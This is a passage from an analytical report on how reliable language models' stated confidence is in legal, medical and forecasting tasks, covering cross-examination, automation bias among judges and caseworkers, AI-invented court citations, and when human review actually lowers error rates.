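*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Demir took passages in which an American court cites an earlier case, removed the court's description of what that case had decided, and asked models to pick the missing description from a list. For some passages the right description wasn't on the list, so the correct answer was "none." On these, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper current models, still picked a wrong description 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its calibration error over the whole test was 29 points. The stated confidence gave no warning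 when no good authority existed, which is when a judge most needs one. Demir's main experiment used low reasoning settings, so the model might do better with more reasoning.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) gave 4 wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10, Perplexity gave 9 and Meta AI gave 19. The prompt told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict. This may have encouraged certainty, but a lawyer in a hurry might well write a similar prompt.

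### Medicine and forecasting

Models' stated confidence is better calibrated in medicine. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions. Calibration error ranged from 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13 for GPT-4o, the oldest model. GPT-5 was the most accurate and almost as well calibrated as Claude. Calibration error also varied widely by subject, from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine. Exam questions are tidier than a claimant's medical file, so these results may not hold for real assessments.

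Forecasting is a cleaner test because a model can't have memorized the result of something that hasn't happened yet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. When the models' confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15–32% of the time.

Nel reports the worst calibration error, 40 points, for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasoned at length, and concludes that reasoning harms calibration. The 40-point figure looks like a scoring mistake. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was yes, but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, so it was probably giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. On that reading, it averaged 80% confidence and was right 65% of the time. This gap of about 15 points is still poor, but it isn't evidence that reasoning harms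 calibration.

Other forecasting results are more favorable. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the strong models typically had calibration errors of 5 points or less, better than the prediction market. Their forecasts weren't necessarily informative, though, since Brier scores in the study, where lower is better, were between 0.18 and 0.22. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found similar scores of 0.18 to 0.19 for four Claude models that had to answer without looking anything up. Always stating the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.22.

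### Whether newer models and longer reasoning help

Models' stated confidence is usually more accurate when they reason before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. Official life tables supplied the true probability. The average calibration error was 4 points for models that reason before answering and 15 for the others.

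More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's Brier score, for which lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 private questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting.

A later release date is a worse guide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of the 15 models in that study, 0.367, though it was newer than several of the others. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 forecast slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

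Question difficulty seems to matter more than either. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When models had to guess an age at death to within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability of a correct answer was about 10%. When the guess only had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81% and the true probability was 92%.

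*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. A leading model picked 87 open problems in mathematics and rated its chances of solving each one. Its ratings averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%). The ratings still helped to rank the problems, since a solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The overconfidence should worry courts, because easy disputes tend to settle and the ones that reach a judge are often hard.

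An older concern is that training models to give answers that people prefer damages their calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's word probabilities were well calibrated before this training and much less so afterward. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers have since found that such models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their word probabilities, though it is still too high. Training aimed at calibration can repair some of the damage. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it made a model much less confident in its wrong answers without making it less accurate.

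### Correcting the numbers with local tests

An agency can correct for a model's overconfidence without waiting for developers to fix it. If the agency tests the model and finds that answers given with 90% confidence are right 72% of the time, it can treat "90%" as 72%, and those answers will no longer pass a 75% threshold.

A common method called temperature scaling corrects a model's stated confidence by dividing the log-odds of every answer by the same number. The number that turns 90% into 72% would turn 60% into 54%, which is a little below the true 58% but close enough for many purposes.

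Correcting a model's stated confidence makes that confidence more accurate but doesn't improve the model's answers. Demir trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples, one using the right answers and the other using another model's probabilities. In both versions, calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 50 points to between 2 and 3. But the version trained on the right answers was correct 75% of the time, compared with 64% for the other.

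A correction can fail when the agency uses the model on a different group of people. Suppose half the claimants in the agency's test qualified for benefits, and 72% of those the model rated 90% likely to qualify did. The agency then uses the model in a program where only 20% of claimants qualify. Even if the model distinguishes qualified from unqualified claimants as well as before, only about 39% of those it rates at 90% will qualify, because of the lower base rate.

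Saka's experiment contains a real example of this. One method combined Claude's scores for each paragraph of a case using a formula that assumed the court finds a violation 90% of the time, although the rate in the sample was 50%. Together with a second way of combining the scores, it raised the calibration error from 16 points to 46. In one case, the national courts had rejected a father's paternity claim as too late. Claude's own estimate of a violation was 70%, and the court did find one, but the formula gave 12% because it treated every paragraph with a score below 90% as evidence against a violation.

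The correction must also be specific to the question. Demir tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and found a calibration error of less than 6 points on legal citations. Sharma and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version on office tasks such as sorting support tickets and found it mostly underconfident. But when they removed a fact from the tickets so that two answers fit equally well, the model still gave one of them an average probability of 89%. An agency whose files are often missing pages should test the model on incomplete files too.

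### Questions without a right answer

Calibration error, like an error rate, can only be measured on questions whose right answers are known. If a model is 90% confident that an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, there is no set of 100 similar questions with agreed answers to test whether it gets about 90 right.

Changing the question can give the number a meaning. "How likely is the Eleventh Circuit to call this landscaping?" has an answer once the court rules, and "What share of Alabama homeowners would call this landscaping?" has one once someone surveys them. Saka's test used the first kind of question, since the models were predicting what a court had decided. But judges may be wrong about the law, so a well-calibrated forecast of their decisions is not a well-calibrated opinion about what the law requires.

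The law may also be unsettled. John and colleagues included problems about a 2018 change to Indian contract law. India's Supreme Court had withdrawn its ruling on whether the change applied to older contracts, so high confidence in either answer would have been a mistake, even if that answer later prevailed.

### How well calibrated judges and experts are

People are often badly calibrated, so it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as were the models Michael and colleagues tested.

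Lawyers are also overconfident. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers met their goals less often than they had predicted, and the experienced ones were no better calibrated than the rest. In a survey by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, about 88% of federal magistrate judges thought that higher courts overturned their decisions less often than those of the typical judge in their group, though at most half of them could be right. The survey shows that judges overrate themselves, but it didn't measure how often they are wrong when they feel 90% sure.

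Expert witnesses are even harder to assess, because they rarely state a probability that anyone later checks. The FBI's hair examiners overstated their certainty for decades without realizing it. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, probably because they state a probability every day and learn the result the next. A judge might wait years to learn that a finding was wrong, or never learn it, but a model's developer can get the same kind of feedback by running the model on thousands of closed files and comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes.

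Few studies directly compare the reliability of models' stated confidence with that of people's. One volunteer took the ConfidenceBench test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But one person's score on puzzles is weak evidence about judges. A proper comparison would give the same closed files to a model and, say, 50 medical experts, ask all of them for a probability, and score everyone the same way. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether a model that states 90% confidence deserves less trust than a doctor who claims to be quite sure.

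### What to show the decision-maker

The worst choice is to pass on the model's stated confidence untested, because the number looks like a measurement. If an agency has no test results, it should leave the number out and tell the official only that the answer is untested.

With test results, an assessment can include a measured accuracy rate: "When this configuration stated 90% on files like this one, it was right 72 times out of 100." With only 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80% (a 95% confidence interval), so the agency couldn't be confident whether these answers meet a 75% threshold. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points either way would take nearly 900 test answers for which the model stated 90%.

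A verbal scale would avoid false precision. Many European forensic laboratories use phrases such as "moderate support," each tied to a range of likelihood ratios. An agency could similarly define "fairly reliable" as right 65–80% of the time in tests. But officials may not look up the definition, and could interpret the phrase differently. If the law sets a threshold, a number with its margin of error seems better, because the official can compare it with the threshold.

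An experiment could settle whether this preference is right. Researchers would give several hundred officials the same closed files with a model's answers, some of them wrong. They would randomly assign each official to see a tested number, a verbal label, the model's own untested number, or no confidence at all. The best format would lead to the most correct decisions, including the most rejections of the model's wrong answers. Boie and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty, but this isn't an improvement if officials also reject correct answers.

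## Whether cross-examination and human review catch the errors

Even a well-tested model gives some wrong answers, and somebody has to notice them before they do harm. People who would leave evidence law as it is expect the opposing party to expose a bad assessment in court. People who want judges to use models as aids, or who want a separate standard for agencies, mostly rely on the judge or official who reads the assessment to catch its errors.

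### What an opponent needs

Suppose the homeowner wants to challenge the insurer's $38,000 repair estimate. Nobody seems to have surveyed what parties in her position receive, but the reported cases suggest something like this:

| What she needs | What she could do with it | What she usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and attached files | Look for loaded wording or missing facts | Whatever the insurer kept and agrees to disclose |
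| Every run | Find out whether the insurer chose the lowest of 20 estimates | The one estimate the insurer submitted |
| The model version and settings | Repeat the assessment | A product name |
| Access for testing | Try the model on houses with known repair bills | Easy access to a public chatbot, but often none to specialist software |
| An expert | Design the test and explain it to the judge | Whatever she can afford |

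The law on disclosing AI prompts is unsettled. One court has treated an expert's prompts as part of his methodology, but Williams notes that at least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation. The two rulings are compatible if protection ends once a party relies on the AI's answer. New York's courts keep their own judges' and staff's prompts as records that can be audited and disclosed, which would be a sensible rule for insurers too.

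National Law Review expected hearings under proposed Rule 707 to force disclosure of error rates, validation studies and the makeup of the training data. If a vendor refused, or let only the police and other favored customers use its tool, courts might have excluded the output, however accurate it was. With the rule on hold, a party opposing the output has to persuade each judge separately.

Cost is the harder problem. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and people who can't afford a lawyer can't afford a data scientist either. In many debt cases the defendant never responds, so the court can enter a default judgment on a claim no one has contested. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) argues that California courts should use AI to help staff check these cases, partly because debt buyers are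 using AI to file more of them. The prediction that this would prevent many unjust outcomes still needs testing, but a tool that flags missing documents could be useful when there is no opponent to point them out.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS is a statistical tool, not a language model, but it posed the same problem for the defense because its developer kept secret how it weighed each factor.

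Loomis's expert testified that COMPAS wasn't designed for decisions about prison and could greatly overestimate a person's risk. This didn't help Loomis, because the trial judge said that the score had only corroborated his own view and that he would have given the same sentence without it. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at knowing what they would have decided without a piece of information, and Loomis had no way to test the claim.

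In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into his score. That would have let him correct a mistaken arrest date, but not discover whether the program gave arrests too much weight. The court also ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who doubted that these limits were enough because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

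*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in 50 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed how likely participants thought the defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

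Judges might respond differently from laypeople. But a general warning doesn't indicate which scores are wrong, so even a trained reader who takes it seriously can only trust every score a little less.

### Telling jurors that machines make mistakes

The same limitation applies to jury instructions. In its draft note to Rule 707, the committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable. Cyberjustice Laboratory describes a model instruction that a retired judge wrote with Microsoft Copilot. It tells jurors that training data, algorithms and bias can affect AI output, and that they should weigh the output's reliability.

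Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, worries about warning jurors too much as well as too little. In remarks reported by Thomson Reuters, she says that too much warning could make jurors "question all evidence, even legitimate evidence." For a calculation or a valuation, the greater risk seems to be that jurors will question too little. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, a warning about AI's mistakes had no significant effect on how often people checked its answers to math problems. Some participants already trusted AI at math, and some said the time limit kept them from checking.

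Specific criticism seems to work better. William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich showed jurors at a county courthouse a simulated trial with a bite-mark expert. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, the jurors found the expert less credible and convicted less often when he admitted under cross-examination that his analysis was subjective, or that he had seen potentially biasing information. This is good evidence for cross-examination, but the effect depended on a witness who could make such admissions. For a chatbot's estimate, the nearest equivalent is a test result, such as "this model was off by more than 20% on one house in ten," or a second printout that contradicts the first. A jury instruction that included such a result would give jurors a specific criticism to weigh.

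### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured its effects on 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Thirty-one worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that each caseworker's chatbot was right 53% to 100% of the time.

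Nearly perfect chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy to 76%, and even the worst ones raised it to 57%. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the 35 questions that ever came with one, from the 38% that caseworkers got right when working alone. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their perception of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

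The figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm:

| Questions | Right alone | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | about 81% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | about 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered caseworkers' accuracy by more than four times as much as a correct one raised it. An agency might therefore do best to offer AI help with unusual cases and let experienced staff handle routine ones without it. This is tentative, because only four of the easy questions came with a wrong suggestion. The caseworkers also had to answer without manuals or Google, so the experiment measured how much they trusted the chatbot, not how well they could check it.

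Mistakes that hurt the person being assessed may be the hardest to correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the right one if the label was AI rather than human. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If benefits officials behave the same way, they will overturn an AI tool's unjustified refusals less often than a colleague's.

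Other studies find much less deference to machines. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 1,700 Japanese participants. Participants chose sentences in fictional murder cases after a judge and an AI system had given conflicting recommendations, and showed no significant preference for either adviser. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, which reanalyzes the data, notes that mitigating circumstances did change the sentences. This attention to the facts is reassuring, but the experiments didn't test whether participants would notice a factual mistake in the AI system's advice.

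Judges often overrule the risk scores they receive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on bail and sentencing, describes one experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone is a poor measure of automation bias, because judges might have made the same decisions nearly as often without the tool. The same caution applies to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment that measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI.

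Overruling a tool isn't always an improvement either. In one sentencing study covered by the review, the defendant's race, age, marital status and job all helped predict when judges would depart from the tool's advice. In another, which had only 62 judges, some did worse than the algorithm and others did better, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have.

Explanations can help people reject bad AI advice, depending on which explanations they see. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants received recommendations from an AI model while predicting people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw analyses written by a language model and selected by the system to suit each decision accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than the other groups did.

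### Pakistan's trial judges

The best evidence that AI can help working judges comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that cites Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

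Districts where about 20% of judges had the chatbot and the special training resolved roughly 1,850 more cases a year than districts where none did, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Appeals per case fell very slightly. A language model also compared opinions that each judge wrote before and after the experiment began. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with the chatbot and special training, compared with 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

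These are impressive results for a tool built on a model as old as GPT-4. The training seems to have mattered a good deal. It steered judges toward improving and summarizing text, where they could easily spot mistakes, and away from open-ended legal questions.

But the experiment doesn't show how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. A court can decide cases faster and still get them wrong, and the losing side will appeal only if it thinks it has grounds and can afford to. The researchers expect to wait several years for useful data on how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

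### Invented citations

Court filings provide evidence of how human review works in ordinary practice, because lawyers must already check what they submit. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation. It had about 712 entries in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 on October 10, 2026 (Vaquill AI, 2026). The latest figure is more than 2,293 (Williams). A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

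The total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Many of the people in the database also had no lawyer. Part of the growth reflects wider use of AI. Williams cites a study in which a detection program flagged AI-written text in about 1% of sampled federal complaints in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Still, these mistakes are the easiest to find, and more than 2,000 got past the people who filed them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the law firm even had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output.

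Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, which according to the R Street Institute included nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes. The judges later told a senator that a law clerk had used Perplexity in one case and an intern had used ChatGPT in the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. In May 2026 Georgia's highest court threw out a trial judge's order in a case where, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge had used invented citations. The prosecutor is barred from appearing before that court for six months.

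In both federal cases, the parties caught errors that the judge's chambers had missed, because they knew the record and had a reason to read the ruling closely. Fear of embarrassment may also be improving review. Willie Epps, a federal magistrate judge in Missouri, says he now checks his clerks' drafts much more critically because he doesn't want to become one of "those headlines" (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*).

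Omissions are much harder to catch, because nothing in a document shows that a controlling precedent is missing. Williams cites a New York judge who considers this a major problem with AI-written filings, which often omit the appellate decisions that bind the court. A database of invented citations would include almost none of these omissions.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring a human reviewer can be worse than having no such rule, because it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets an agency adopt something it would otherwise have had to reject. The rule also lets the agency and the vendor blame the caseworker who failed to catch the tool's mistake.

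People generally consider decisions by algorithms less fair than decisions by judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions, and finds that giving a human the final say can reduce this gap. The participants were reacting to a description of the procedure, so a reviewer could make a system look fairer without correcting any errors.

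Green's first claim is too pessimistic as a general rule. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did better with AI suggestions than without them, and some judges improve on the algorithms they use. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to show that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. He would then let the public review the agency's case for the tool. This remedy doesn't depend on his first claim, because an agency with good reviewers should have little trouble showing that its oversight works.

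### When review lowers the error rate

Williams notes that good reliance on a tool involves two rates: how often a reviewer catches wrong answers and how often the reviewer accepts right ones. For a yes/no decision, they determine the final error rate:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly overrules. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time, and an official corrects 40% of its wrong answers but overrules 5% of its right ones. The uncorrected errors are 6% of all answers and the wrongly overruled answers are another 4.5%, so the final error rate is 10.5%, slightly higher than without review.

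Review helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the model's error rate and *c* and *f* are the official's chances of overruling a wrong answer and a right one. With a 10% error rate, the official must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At a 2% error rate, the ratio must exceed 49. So as models improve, casual second-guessing does more harm, and officials need stronger grounds for disagreeing.

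Officials are most likely to have such grounds when they can check an answer against its source in less time than it would take to redo the work. Page references make this possible for facts in a long transcript, but not for facts the summary left out. Having officials write down their own view before they see the model's also helps. In experiments with simulated criminal cases, wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before making up their minds, and the FBI adopted a similar safeguard for fingerprints after the Madrid mistake. Recording a view first uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, so an agency might reserve it for refusals and for the kinds of file the model handles badly in tests.

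Officials also need time to check the model's assessments and permission to disagree with them. A caseworker who must get through 30 files a day and write a memo each time she departs from the model will learn to go along with it.

### A trial with planted errors

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some for them to find. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them.

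A benefits agency could test how often its officials catch wrong assessments by using closed files for which independent doctors have established the right answer. It would randomly divide 300 officials into three equal groups. One group would see only the files, one would also see the model's assessments, and one would see the assessments after recording its own answers. Each official would decide 40 files at a normal working pace. In the two groups that see assessments, four of each official's 40 assessments would be wrong, two in the claimant's favor and two against, and at least one of the four would be wrong because it left out an important document. With 400 wrong assessments per group, the agency could estimate the share its officials catch to within roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more if some officials are much better than others.

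The agency should assign each official to one group, so that no official handles both files with assessments and files without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can change how far judges follow a tool. For example, an official who has just caught two mistakes may read the next file more suspiciously than she would in her ordinary work. For the same reason, the agency should later repeat the test in live cases with far fewer planted errors, and correct each planted error before a letter goes out.

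If officials corrected 70% of the wrong assessments and overruled only 2% of the right ones, review would cut a 10% error rate to 4.8%. If they corrected 20% and overruled 3%, the final rate would be 10.7%, and the agency couldn't honestly call their review a safeguard. If the officials who worked without assessments made the fewest mistakes, the agency shouldn't use the tool for these decisions unless the time it saves is worth the extra errors.
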